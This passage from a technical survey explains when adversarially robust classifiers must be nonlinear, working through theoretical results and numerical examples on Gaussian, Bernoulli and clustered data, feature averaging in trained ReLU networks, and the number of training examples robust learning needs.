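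Schmidt and colleagues prove that for ε above 3τ, every linear rule with its threshold at zero has a robust risk of at least 1/6, whatever its weights. They multiply each input by the label and by the sign of its weight, then bound the product above by the sum of two parts. The first part is 1 with probability 2τ and otherwise 0, and the second is symmetric about zero. By Markov's inequality, the weighted sum of the first parts is at most 3τ times the sum of the absolute weights with probability at least 1/3. Given the first parts, the weighted sum of the second parts is zero or negative at least half the time. Both happen with probability at least 1/6, and the attacker can then remove the whole margin.

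The true minimum is probably much higher than 1/6. In the example, with ε just above 0.15, a linear rule can take a majority vote of five inputs and ignore the other 995. The five votes always add up to at least 1 in absolute value, and the attacker can shift the total by only slightly more than 0.75, so the attack never changes the result. But each input is only weakly predictive, so the vote is wrong 41% of the time. With equal weights and a threshold at zero, no other number of inputs gives a lower error under attack.

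### What the gap between the values contributes

Without an attacker, the problem is about as easy with Gaussian inputs as with binary inputs that have the same class means and variances. At ε = 2τ, a constant shift makes the Gaussian classes identical. The same shift gives the binary classes equal means, but one class then takes the values 0.9 and −1.1 and the other takes 1.1 and −0.9, so a nonlinear rule can still recover each input's original value.

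Taking signs first can be robust even if the gap is not completely empty. Suppose each input in the example also has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2, and ε = 0.5. The attack can flip the sign of an input that agrees with the label only if the noise moves that input more than 0.5 toward the opposite sign, which happens 0.6% of the time. The robust risk is then 0.15%. But the inputs agree with their class so weakly that a few more flips can reverse the vote, and at a standard deviation of 0.375 the robust risk is 50%.

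Schmidt and colleagues tested this on images by replacing the first layer of a network with a fixed one that thresholds each pixel. On MNIST, networks with this layer needed far fewer training images to become robust. Against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the layer alone gave nearly the best robustness known at the time. On CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs have no such gap between pixel values, the layer made no significant difference.

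### The number of examples a linear rule needs

The hidden pattern usually has to be learned, which makes a linear rule less robust. Take 10,000 inputs and τ = 0.125. A single training example, multiplied by its label, matches the pattern in about 62.5% of places. A linear rule that uses this product as its weights almost never errs on unaltered inputs, but its average margin disappears at ε = 0.0625, compared with 0.25 for a linear rule that uses the true pattern. If the rule instead takes the sign of each input before applying the same learned weights, it is protected against any ε below 1.

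A majority vote over about 40 examples recovers 95% of the pattern and raises the linear rule's limit to 0.225. The number of examples needed grows like 1/τ². Schmidt and colleagues let τ shrink like d^(−1/4), which keeps the problem learnable from one example but makes the number needed to recover 95% of the pattern grow like √d.

Their theorem covers every method that outputs a linear rule. If the pattern is random, τ is at most 1/4, ε is below 3τ, and the number of examples is at most

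ε²γ² / (5000 · τ⁴ · ln(4d/γ)),

then the expected robust risk is at least 1/2 − γ, for any γ between 0 and 1/2. The constant makes the bound far too weak for real problems. With ε = 2τ, γ = 1/4 and the smallest τ for which Schmidt and colleagues guarantee 1% error from one example, d must be close to a trillion before the theorem excludes learning from a single example. In the Gaussian version of the problem, a similar cost in examples applies to all rules, not just linear ones.

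### When the robust rule is hard to compute

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) wanted to show that robustness can require a more complex rule even with unlimited training data and computing time. His first construction is the Bernoulli model with τ = 0.01 and a pattern of all plus signs, so each input equals the label 51% of the time.

With 10,000 inputs, the rule that adds them all up is wrong 2.3% of the time. If each input changes by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, the error rises only to 2.7%, because the random changes mostly cancel. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.5 can push them all in the same direction and cause an error almost every time. Nakkiran states that all linear rules fail for ε between 0.01 and 1, but the lower limit should be 2τ = 0.02, because adding up enough inputs still works for ε between 0.01 and 0.02.

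Nakkiran also proves a trade-off for linear rules that add up some of the inputs and ignore the rest. Using more inputs makes such a rule more accurate without an attack but, for any fixed ε above 0.02, drives its robust risk towards 100%. The task in this construction does not force the trade-off, since taking signs first gives both the lowest standard risk and the lowest robust risk. Researchers had observed a similar trade-off in trained networks, and some had argued that the task itself can force it.

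Rounding adds very little to a linear rule, but in Nakkiran's second construction, the robust rule is far more complex than the accurate one. The input consists of n random bits and one extra number. The label is g(bits), where g is a fixed function with values 0 and 1, and the extra number is ε when the label is 1 and 0 when it is 0.

Without an attack, a linear rule that looks only at the extra number makes no errors. But an attacker can set that number to ε/2 for every input, so a robust rule has to compute the label from the bits. If ε is below 1/2, rounding recovers the bits, so a rule with no robust errors exists. However, most functions of n bits have no description much shorter than a full table of their values, which has about 10¹⁵ entries for n = 50. If g is such a function, every rule that runs in fewer than about 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c, does hardly better than guessing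 under attack.

The extra number stands out from the bits, so Nakkiran also gives a version in which every input is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This version encodes the label and the bits in the differences between pairs of inputs. Its simple rule is no longer linear, but it is still fast and resists random noise.

Nakkiran concedes that a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests considering one that is hard for networks of the size in use. The construction proves that the gap between accurate and robust rules can be exponential, but gives no reason to expect such a gap in a particular dataset.

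Prach and Lampert (2024) use nearly the same construction in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* to show that learning a robust rule can also require exponentially many examples. Their inputs are d − 1 random signs, which determine the label through an unknown function, and one small number that reveals the label. After the attacker erases the small number, a learner can know the label only for combinations of signs that appeared in the training data. With n examples, the average robust risk is therefore at least 1/2 − n/2^d. For a million examples and 27 inputs, this bound is 49.3%.

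They also looked for this structure in CIFAR-10 by splitting the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them.

| Components kept, out of 3,072 | Share of variance | Test accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| All but the first 512 | about 2% | about 85% |
| The last 1,024 | 0.02% | about 39% |
| The first 16 | about 72% | about 43% |

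Directions with little variance therefore carry much of the information about the label, and a small change can erase it. Prach and Lampert then kept the first 16 components and all those after the first 512. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on these images, but robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy. The result supports the idea that some useful signals are too weak for a robust rule to use. It doesn't show that a linear rule could use them, because the networks that used the weak directions were nonlinear.

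### A rule that has to combine two signals

In these constructions, the robust rule does not need the weak signal. But *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) describes data for which the robust rule must use both an easy signal and a nonlinear one.

Each input has a number u and p random bits. The label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independent of the bits, and determines which side of a threshold ρ the number u is on. The parity of k chosen bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the label equals this parity, u is within ε of ρ; otherwise, u is between 2ε and 3ε from ρ.

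The linear rule that compares u with ρ makes no errors without an attack. But half of all inputs have u within ε of ρ, and an attacker who can change each coordinate by ε can push u across ρ in all of them. The robust rule uses the parity of the rounded bits when u is within ε of ρ, and otherwise uses the side of ρ on which u lies. It withstands every change smaller than ε if ε is below 1/2. The bits alone would be useless, since their parity equals the label only half the time.

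No linear rule performs nearly as well. The attacker can move u to exactly ρ whenever it starts within ε of ρ. The rule then has to compute the parity from the bits, and a result by Aspnes and colleagues, which the proof also uses, limits how well a linear rule can do this. For k = 10, every linear rule gets at least 386 of the 1,024 bit combinations wrong. Half of all inputs are close to ρ, so its robust risk is at least about 19%. A polynomial must have degree at least k to compute the parity without errors.

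Comparing ε with μ does not show that the linear rule is vulnerable here. Half the difference between the class means of u is 1.5ε, so the rule's average margin stays positive under attack, even though half of the inputs have a margin below ε.

Unlike Nakkiran's hard function, a parity is easy to learn. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues first estimate ρ, then find the relevant bits by Gaussian elimination, using a number of examples roughly proportional to p. They state that the learned rule withstands changes up to ε, but their construction guarantees only about 3ε/4 because they estimate ρ and widen the zone in which the parity determines the prediction.

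They built the example to illustrate a failure of adversarial training. A model trained against a one-step attack can become robust and then lose all its robustness within a few passes over the data, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. To provoke it, they added to each CIFAR-10 image a faint pattern that identified its class. With attacks limited to 4/255 and 6/255 per pixel value, models trained on the original images kept their robustness, but models trained on the altered images lost it when the pattern was about as strong as the attack.

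In one experiment, the pattern had strength 8/255 and the attack 6/255. With ordinary training, the network used only the pattern. With training against a stronger, multi-step attack, it used both the pattern and the original image. With training against the one-step attack, it also used both until training collapsed around the eighth pass, after which it used only the pattern. So even a network that can represent the robust rule may return to the easy signal if the training attack is too weak to penalize relying on it.

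### Sparse hidden features

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, study a model closer to images, where each input combines a few hidden features. The input is x = Mz plus noise. The columns of M are d perpendicular directions, one for each feature. About k of the d entries of z are nonzero, with absolute values between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights of similar size.

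Without noise, a linear rule can compute this sum without error. But it gives weight to all d features, even though only k of them are active in any one input. An attacker can change all the inactive features slightly in the same direction.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, exactly 25 of which are active in each input, with random values of +0.2 or −0.2, and the label is the sign of their sum. A Euclidean attacker with radius ε can change every feature by ε/100, which shifts the sum by 100ε. The linear rule starts to fail at ε = 0.002, misclassifying the 31% of inputs whose sum is ±0.2. At ε = 0.02, it fails on 96% of inputs. Other weights cannot fix this, because μ has length 0.008 and every linear rule's average margin is negative when ε exceeds that length.

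The nonlinear rule measures each feature, sets values between −0.1 and 0.1 to zero and adds up the rest. An attacker with ε below 0.1 cannot push an inactive feature out of that range or an active one into it. The attacker can only change the 25 active values, which shifts the sum by at most 5ε. The rule therefore makes no errors until ε reaches 0.04, which is √(d/k) = 20 times the linear rule's limit. In general, Allen-Zhu and Li show that linear rules fail at a radius of order 1/√d, while the thresholded rule withstands any radius well below 1/√k.

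A network with ReLU units can compute nearly the same rule, because a ReLU unit with a negative offset outputs zero for weak signals. Ordinary training does not find such a network. Allen-Zhu and Li prove, for a two-layer network and k = d^0.36, that gradient descent on unaltered data reaches almost perfect standard accuracy but almost zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Each useful unit learns one hidden feature plus a small amount of all the others, which they call a dense mixture. An ordinary input contains few features and hardly affects this mixture, so ordinary training does not remove it. An attacker can change the input along the mixture and affect all the units together.

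Adversarial training starting from this network removes most of the mixtures. It changes the weights by only a small fraction of their size, and the network then resists every attack up to a radius slightly below 1/√k. A nonlinear model is therefore necessary for robustness here, but not sufficient.

Their lower bound for simpler models also covers polynomials of any fixed degree and kernel methods based on the network's random initial weights. For small enough k, these models have a robust risk of nearly 1/2 even if the attacker can change each coordinate by only k^(−100). The theorem depends heavily on very large d to reach such a small radius. A linear rule with equal weights fails at a change of about 1/d per coordinate, so for k = 2 it would fail at this radius only with more than 10³⁰ inputs. The example with 10,000 features is better evidence for problems of ordinary size.

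Several later papers examine why networks mix features. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) builds on dense mixtures to explain why ordinary training can improve adversarial training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that the main cause may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In small artificial networks, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed superposition. They also found the second effect in ResNet18, a standard image network.

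*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarially trained toy models represent fewer features than normally trained ones when each feature is absent from roughly 80% to 90% of inputs. Both kinds of model drop most features when features are present more often, and keep all of them when features are very rare. Superposition cannot be the only cause of mixing, because gradient descent also mixes Allen-Zhu and Li's features, which are perpendicular and don't outnumber the dimensions.

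### How large the gap can be for Gaussian inputs

The exponential gap in Nakkiran's second construction depends on the inputs being corners of a cube. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) show that no such gap exists if the inputs from all classes together follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the attacker's changes are measured in Euclidean distance. The labels may depend on the inputs in any way, so this differs from the problem with one Gaussian cloud per class, and the best rule can be far from linear.

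A rule has boundary profile K if, for every distance r, at most a share Kr of inputs lie within r of its decision boundary. For half-spaces and balls, K is bounded by a constant that does not depend on the dimension d. The algorithm takes labelled examples and a radius ε, and finds a rule whose standard risk is at most a small amount s above the minimum among all rules with profile K. The share of inputs within ε of the new rule's boundary is at most a constant times Kε. If Kε is no larger than about s, the running time is d to a power of about K²/s², up to logarithmic factors.

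For fixed K and s, this is polynomial in the number of inputs, and it nearly matches known lower bounds for learning without a robustness requirement. Any rule that is robust at all distances therefore has a robust approximation that is not exponentially harder to compute. The algorithm is still far from practical, since the exponent is already about 100 when K = 1 and s = 0.1.

Parity shows why the gaps between discrete inputs matter. If ten inputs are all +1 or −1, rounding recovers the parity of their signs after any change smaller than 1. If the ten inputs are standard normal instead, at least one of them lies within 0.1 of zero in 56% of cases, and moving that input across zero flips the parity. Parity is therefore not robust on Gaussian data, so the algorithm would not have to match it.

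Lange and colleagues also note that we cannot simply drop the Gaussian assumption. If the inputs are exponentially many points, all far apart, then any labelling of them is robust, and a learner may need exponentially many examples to find the correct one.

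## When a class has several clusters or there is a third class

For two Gaussian classes of the same shape, the best robust rule is linear only because each class forms a single cluster. If one class has a second cluster, or there is a third class, a linear rule can lose most of its accuracy under attack, even if all the clusters have the same shape. With many clusters, ordinary network training still tends to produce an almost linear rule, which is much more fragile than necessary.

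### One class on both sides of the other

Suppose class +1 follows N(0, 1), half of class −1 follows N(−4, 1) and the other half follows N(4, 1). The classes are equally common, and ε = 0.5. Both classes have mean zero, so Fisher's linear discriminant, which relies on a difference between class means, cannot separate them.

The best rule predicts +1 between −2.23 and 2.23. It has a standard risk of 3.2% and a robust risk of 9.3%. The best single threshold, placed at either end of this interval, has a robust risk of 29.6% because it mislabels nearly all of one outer cluster, which holds a quarter of the data.

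A single attack is enough to prove that no rule beats the interval. This attack moves every input of class −1 towards zero by 0.5. It moves every input of class +1 away from zero by half its distance from zero, up to a maximum of 0.5. After the attack, class +1 is denser between −2.23 and 2.23, and class −1 is denser everywhere else. The interval is therefore the Bayes rule for the attacked inputs. It errs on 9.3% of them, and every other rule errs on at least as many.

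A quadratic rule does almost as well here. If we treat class −1 as a single wide Gaussian with variance 17, the earlier formula for classes with equal means puts the thresholds at ±2.32, and the robust risk is 9.4%. But a quadratic rule has at most two thresholds on a line, so it fails when the clusters switch between classes more than twice.

You can check a dataset for this problem by finding the clusters within each class and comparing two distances. The first is half the distance between the two class means. At Euclidean attack strengths beyond this, no linear rule keeps a positive average margin. The second is half the smallest distance between two clusters with different labels, which is how far the attacker must move each of those clusters to make them coincide. The two distances are equal when each class has one cluster. In this example they are 0 and 2, so a nonlinear rule could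 do better than any linear one over a wide range of attack strengths.

### Three classes in a row

Dobriban and colleagues study three Gaussian classes with covariance Σ = I whose means lie on a line. Class 0 is centred at the origin, class +1 at a distance λ₊ on one side and class −1 at a distance λ₋ on the other. The classes have proportions π₀, π₊ and π₋. The attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, which is less than half the smaller of λ₊ and λ₋.

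Without an attacker, the Bayes rule compares each input's position along the line of means with two thresholds. We call any rule of this form an interval rule. The best interval rule under attack takes one of two forms.

- *It keeps the middle class.* The thresholds are

  c₊ = λ₊/2 + ln(π₀/π₊)/(λ₊ − 2ε) and c₋ = −λ₋/2 − ln(π₀/π₋)/(λ₋ − 2ε),

  and they are more than 2ε apart. Each is the best robust threshold between the middle class and one of its neighbours.
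- *It drops the middle class.* Both thresholds equal

  c = (λ₊ − λ₋)/2 + ln(π₋/π₊)/(λ₊ + λ₋ − 2ε),

  the best robust threshold between the two outer classes. The rule never answers 0.

The rule never predicts the middle class when π₀ is at most some multiple of √(π₊π₋). Setting the robust risks of the forms with and without that class equal gives the multiple.

A middle region narrower than 2ε is worse than none. Every point in it lies within ε of its border, so the attacker can push every input of class 0 out of it. The region therefore protects no inputs of class 0, and the attacker can push inputs from the outer classes into it.

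With three equally common classes at −2, 0 and 2 and ε = 0.5, the robust risk is 37.8% if there is no middle region. Adding one around zero and widening it raises the risk to 43.9% at a width of 1, which is 2ε. The risk then falls to 41.1% at a width of 2 before rising again. It therefore has two local minima, and the best thresholds jump when a small change in ε or in the class shares changes which minimum is lower.

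| ε | Robust risk, middle class kept | Robust risk, middle class dropped | Best thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2% | 34.9% | −1 and 1 |
| 0.25 | 30.2% | 36.0% | −1 and 1 |
| 0.4 | 36.6% | 37.0% | −1 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 37.8% | both 0 |

The jump happens at an ε of about 0.41. The class shares matter just as much. Without an attacker, the Bayes rule predicts the middle class once it makes up 6.3% of the data. At ε = 0.5, the optimal robust rule predicts it only once its share reaches 37.9%, and its region is 2.4 units wide as soon as it appears. As with constant answers in the two-class case, a robustly trained model that never predicts one of its classes has not necessarily failed.

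If the attacker may change every feature by up to ε, the weights jump too. For classes centred at −μ, 0 and μ, Dobriban and colleagues show that the best interval rule soft-thresholds μ at 2ε if it keeps the middle class, but at ε if it drops that class. Neighbouring classes are half as far apart as the outer two, so a feature with a mean between ε and 2ε helps separate the outer classes but not neighbouring ones.

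### What is proved about all three-class rules

The formulas above give the best interval rule. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that no other rule does better, and they prove two partial results.

One result holds for all class shares and distances, but only compares the interval rule with rules that either never output 0 or keep the outer regions (those for +1 and −1) more than 2ε apart. The proof follows the two-class argument and replaces the outer regions with half-spaces. The separation matters for class 0 because it keeps the enlargements of the outer regions from overlapping. The error on class 0 is then the sum of two probabilities, and replacing each region with a half-space reduces both.

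The other result covers all rules, but only if the middle class is rare enough. It uses the contraction argument, shifting the outer classes towards the middle by ε and leaving the middle class in place. If the Bayes rule for the shifted classes never predicts the middle class, its standard risk on those classes equals its robust risk in the original problem, so it is optimal. In the example with means at −2, 0 and 2 and equally common outer classes, this argument proves that never predicting the middle class is optimal when that class's share is at most 14%. The best interval rule never predicts the middle class for shares up to 37.9%.

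Dobriban and colleagues also explain why neither proof extends to the general case. For the isoperimetric argument, they give a rule for classes at −1, 0 and 1 with ε = 0.3. The rule predicts −1 below 1, +1 from 1 to 2.15, 0 from 2.15 to 4, and +1 above 4. Under attack it errs on 4.5% of class −1, 99.3% of class 0 and 81.5% of class +1. An interval rule that does at least as well on both outer classes needs a lower threshold of at least 1.00 and an upper threshold of at most 1.60. Its middle region is then narrower than 2ε, so it errs on all of class 0. The two-class proof depends on finding a replacement that is at least as good on every class, and no interval rule meets that condition here. The example does not refute the conjecture, because the rule is poor overall. If half the data belong to class 0 and a quarter to each outer class, its robust risk is 71.1%, compared with 49.5% for the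 best interval rule.

The contraction argument fails because a constant shift cannot push the middle class outwards on both sides, which is also why it fails with equal means and unequal variances. For three equally common classes at −1, 0 and 1 and ε = 0.3, constant shifts give a lower bound of at most 49.1%, while the best interval rule has a robust risk of 49.5%. Dobriban and colleagues print 56% instead, which is the risk if the rule keeps the middle class, but their conclusion that the bound and the risk differ still holds.

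When λ₊ = λ₋ = λ and the outer classes are equally common, an attack can close this gap by moving each input of the middle class by its own amount, as in the example with a split class. Dobriban and colleagues do not consider such attacks. The attack shifts both outer classes towards the middle by ε and moves the inputs of class 0 outwards as follows.

- If the interval rule keeps the middle class, move the inputs at c₊ − ε to the threshold c₊ and shift everything further out by ε too. Working inwards from there, choose the movements so that class 0 has exactly the same weighted density as the nearer outer class. Once the required movement falls to zero, leave the remaining inputs in place.
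- If the interval rule drops the middle class, start at zero and work outwards, again matching the density of the nearer outer class wherever class 0 would otherwise be denser. When the movement stops growing, shift all inputs further out by the same amount.

No input has to move more than ε. If inputs moved by exactly ε, class 0 would be denser than its neighbour inside the threshold, so inputs further in need to move less for the densities to match. The interval rule is then a Bayes rule for the attacked inputs and makes as many errors on them as under its own worst attack. Therefore, no rule can make fewer errors against its worst attack. In the example with means at −2, 0 and 2, ε = 0.5 and a middle share of 37.9%, the attack moves an input at 0.1 to 0.30, one at 0.3 to 0.70 and one at 0.7 to 1.20.

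This proves the conjecture in the symmetric case, in any number of dimensions. The conjecture was still open for outer classes of different sizes or at different distances when Dobriban and colleagues revised their paper in February 2022. They do not expect interval rules to be optimal if the three means do not lie on a line.

### Many clusters in many dimensions

A high-dimensional space can hold many clusters that are all about equally far apart, while only a few well-separated clusters fit on a line. With many such clusters, a linear rule can classify unaltered inputs almost perfectly and still be far from robust.

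Suppose inputs have 10,000 features and form 100 equally common clusters, 50 per class. The cluster means are perpendicular to each other and have length 100, and each feature has noise of variance 1. The natural linear rule's weights are the sum of the positive clusters' means minus the sum of the negative clusters' means. Inputs lie an average of 10 from this rule's boundary, with a standard deviation of 1, so the rule almost never errs without an attack.

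The cluster means are 141 apart, so a rule that gives each input the label of the nearest cluster mean errs on fewer than one input in a million even at ε = 65. The linear rule fails on half of all inputs at ε = 10 and on nearly all at ε = 15. No other linear rule keeps every cluster mean on the correct side of its boundary and more than 10 away from it. A linear rule can protect a few clusters better only by protecting others less.

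With K such clusters, split equally between the classes and with means of length 1, no linear rule can keep every mean more than 1/√K from its boundary, while the nearest-mean rule keeps them 1/√2 away.

| Number of clusters | Linear rule | Nearest cluster mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

With two clusters the distances are equal, because each class is then a single Gaussian cluster.

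Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, ask which kind of rule a trained network resembles. They consider k clusters in d dimensions with nearly perpendicular means of length √d and noise of standard deviation at most 1 per feature. They first show that a network with one ReLU unit per cluster can be robust. Each unit has weights along its cluster's mean and a negative offset that switches it off for inputs from every other cluster. For large d, this network classifies almost every input correctly, and an attacker needs a change longer than √d/8 to alter the label. No rule can increase this distance by more than a constant factor, because the clusters are only a constant multiple of √d apart.

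Training leads to a different kind of network. Frei and colleagues analyse two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work showed that once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the network's weights approaches a stationary point of the problem of fitting every training example with a fixed margin using the smallest possible weights. Frei and colleagues prove that every network at such a point generalises well but is fragile. If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, changing almost any input by a distance of about √(d/k) can flip the network's label.

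The same change works for every input of a class and for every network that training might produce. It points along the weights of the natural linear rule, so an attacker needs to know only the cluster means and their labels. Using a wider network does not prevent this, because the theorem holds for any width.

The theorem's conditions are strict. With noise of standard deviation 1, even two clusters satisfy them only in more than a million dimensions. With noise of standard deviation 0.01 and 10,000 dimensions, they allow up to 26 perpendicular clusters.

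### How training merges the clusters

Frei and colleagues show that the trained network is sensitive to the same direction as the linear rule, but they don't determine which function it computes. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjecture that when training starts from very small weights, the network ends up with effectively two units, one pointing along the sum of the positive cluster means and the other along the sum of the negative ones.

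Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this for gradient descent with ordinary finite steps, perpendicular cluster means and fixed output weights. They call the effect feature averaging because each unit learns an average of the clusters in its class instead of a single cluster. The proof requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, but the effect does not seem to depend on this. In an experiment with 3,072 dimensions, ten clusters and 1,000 training examples, each unit was about equally aligned with all five clusters of its class.

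The averaged network is almost exactly linear. It outputs max(0, a) − max(0, b), where a and b are the weighted sums that enter the positive and the negative unit. Whenever at least one sum is positive, the output has the same sign as a − b, the score of the natural linear rule. The network therefore gives the same label as that rule on almost all inputs and has the same small margin of order √(d/k).

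When each class has many clusters, a network that stays close to a linear rule even on attacked inputs is therefore less robust than another rule could be. This differs from the case of one Gaussian cluster per class, where a low robust risk implies that a rule is close to the best half-space.

One can't see this from ordinary test inputs. In the example with 100 clusters, the nearest-mean rule and the linear rule are both almost always right on unaltered inputs, so they almost always give the same label. One has to compare a network with the linear rule on inputs moved along the linear rule's weights. After a move of 15 towards the other class, the averaged network and the linear rule are both wrong almost every time, while the nearest-mean rule is still right.

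### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal trace the averaging to early training, when the weights are still small and the units mainly change direction. A unit with a positive output weight turns towards the positive clusters that activate it and away from the negative ones. With ordinary ReLU units, all these clusters influence its direction equally, so the unit settles near their average.

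They replace the ReLU output with

max(0, wᵀx)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹,

which is the usual output multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, raised to the power p − 1. With p = 3, an input at an angle of 60 degrees produces only a quarter of the usual output. The clusters nearest to a unit's direction now pull hardest, so a unit that leans slightly towards one cluster keeps turning towards it.

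When the cluster means have length 1 and there is little noise, Min and Vidal prove that the averaged network fails against changes slightly longer than 1/√K, while a network with one unit per cluster and p of at least 2 withstands changes of length almost √2/2. As of 2024, it was only a conjecture that training finds this second network when p is at least 3 but not too large. They proved part of the mechanism for training data made up of the exact cluster means. With p = 1, units close to the class average stay there, and with p of at least 3, units that start away from it never get close.

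Their simulations matched the conjecture. They trained networks of 2,000 units on ten clusters, six of them positive, in 1,000 dimensions. With p = 1, the important units pointed along the two class averages. With p = 3, they pointed along the ten cluster means, and the network was much more robust.

They also tested the new units on images. In one task, networks distinguished even handwritten digits from odd ones, so each class contained five digits. Networks with a larger p were more robust and slightly more accurate on unaltered images. But their units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain. Min and Vidal suggest the gain comes from hidden features that vary in more directions. In the other task, they sorted the 256 classes of an object-recognition dataset into ten arbitrary groups and trained only the final layers of a network on fixed image features.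 Accuracy and robustness again increased with p.

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, later proved that training does reach a robust rule when the data are Gaussian clusters with perpendicular means of length 1. They determine the largest Euclidean attack that any rule can withstand while staying accurate, and show that gradient flow on a two-layer network with the modified units finds a rule that withstands it, without seeing any adversarial examples. The fragility of Frei and colleagues' networks therefore comes from combining this training method with ReLU units, not from clustered data alone.

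### Finer labels

Another remedy is to keep the ordinary ReLU units and change the labels. Li and colleagues train the network to predict which cluster an input belongs to, then add up the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class. They prove that each unit aligns with a single cluster mean, and that the resulting two-class rule withstands input changes of order √d, the best possible order.

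Cluster labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but is still fragile at a radius of order √(d/k). Its score for each cluster uses that cluster's mean plus the sum of all the cluster means in its class, so a small change along the class averages lowers all the scores of one class and raises those of the other. Gradient descent with cluster labels happens to avoid this solution.

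To test the idea on images, they split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and the handwritten digits into even and odd. They trained one ResNet18 network with the two group labels and another with all ten labels, whose outputs they combined into the same two groups. Under simulated Euclidean attacks, the network trained with ten labels was more robust on both datasets, as it was on artificial clusters. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, they retrained only the last two layers of a network. The units trained with two labels were about equally aligned with the features of all five original classes in their group, whereas those trained with ten labels were mostly aligned with the features of one class.

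These experiments used groups whose finer labels were already known. If a dataset has only two labels but its classes contain visible subtypes, such as several kinds of tumour under "malignant", the result is a reason to record the subtype.

### When training moves slowly towards the robust rule

Even if training tends towards the most robust rule, it may do so very slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network of two ReLU units trained on just two inputs, −1 and +1, one from each class. The most robust threshold is 0, at distance 1 from both inputs. They prove that gradient descent moves the threshold to 0, but that for almost every starting point its distance from 0 shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

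The threshold's position is a fraction whose numerator approaches a constant set by the starting weights and whose denominator grows with the weights, which increase only like ln t. Halving the threshold's distance from the midpoint therefore requires squaring the number of training steps. For example, a threshold that is 0.1 from the midpoint after a thousand steps would still be about 0.05 away after a million.

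Smorodinsky and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster. The practical loss in their example is small because a threshold at 0.1 already has 90% of the largest possible margin. But a network that averages 100 clusters has only about a seventh of the margin it could have, and longer training does not recover the rest.

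## Learning the rule and checking the answer on real data

The formulas for the best robust rule use the class means and the covariance matrix, which usually must be estimated from training examples. For Gaussian classes, learning a robust rule takes more examples than learning an ordinary one, sometimes far more. For other data there is no formula for the best rule, but one can compare a linear rule's error with that of a nonlinear rule and with a lower limit that applies to every rule.

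### Learning the best rule for two Gaussian classes

Dan and colleagues use estimates of μ and Σ in the procedure for finding the best rule. For equally common classes centred at μ and −μ, they estimate μ by multiplying each training input by its label and averaging the results. They estimate Σ from the same data, then find the shift z and the weights w as if both estimates were exact.

With d features and n training examples, the excess robust risk of this rule is at most of order

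r · exp(−r²/2) · d/n,

where r is the distance of each contracted mean from the midpoint, in standard deviations. No method can do much better on every problem with the same r. By the contraction bound, a robust rule is at least as hard to learn as an ordinary rule for the contracted problem, and known limits for that problem are smaller than the formula above only by a factor of order r².

The published paper states the rate in terms of the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, which is 2r, so its exponential is exp(−ratio²/8). The abstract of Dan and colleagues on the proceedings website has 1/2 instead of 1/8, which is correct only if the symbol in the abstract stands for r rather than 2r.

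Suppose the running example has 1,000 features, with the means still 4 apart, a Euclidean attacker with ε = 0.5 and a covariance matrix known to be I. Getting within one percentage point of the smallest standard risk takes about 1,400 examples, while getting that close to the smallest robust risk takes about 3,200. The attacker brings the means closer together, so more inputs lie near the boundary, where an error in the estimated weights changes the label.

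For the same n, the attacker multiplies the excess risk by about exp((‖μ‖² − r²)/2), which is 2.4 in this example. If the means are 12 apart and ε = 4, the factor is about nine million, mainly because almost no unaltered input lies near the boundary, so even a poor estimate of the weights causes almost no errors without an attack.

A simpler method uses the estimate of μ itself as the weights. When Σ = I, it converges to the Bayes rule, which may not be the best robust rule. In one of the simulations by Dan and colleagues, the first of 50 features has mean 1.1, the others have mean 0.1, and an attacker can change every feature by 0.1. Even with unlimited data, the simpler method has a robust risk of 19.9%, compared with 15.9% for the best rule, which gives the 49 weak features zero weight.

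### When one example is enough without an attacker

Schmidt and colleagues found a much larger gap for attacks that change every feature a little. In their Gaussian model, μ has length √d and the noise in each feature has standard deviation σ, which is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). A single training example, multiplied by its label, gives the weights of a linear classifier whose error without an attack is at most 1%. If the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, reaching a robust risk of 1% takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4.

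The weights learned from one example are mostly noise. If every mean is 1 or −1, the weighted sum has an average margin of about d, while the attacker can lower it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 0.8 · εσd. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The average margin therefore stays positive under attack once n exceeds about 0.64 · ε²σ², which grows like √d when σ grows like d^(1/4).

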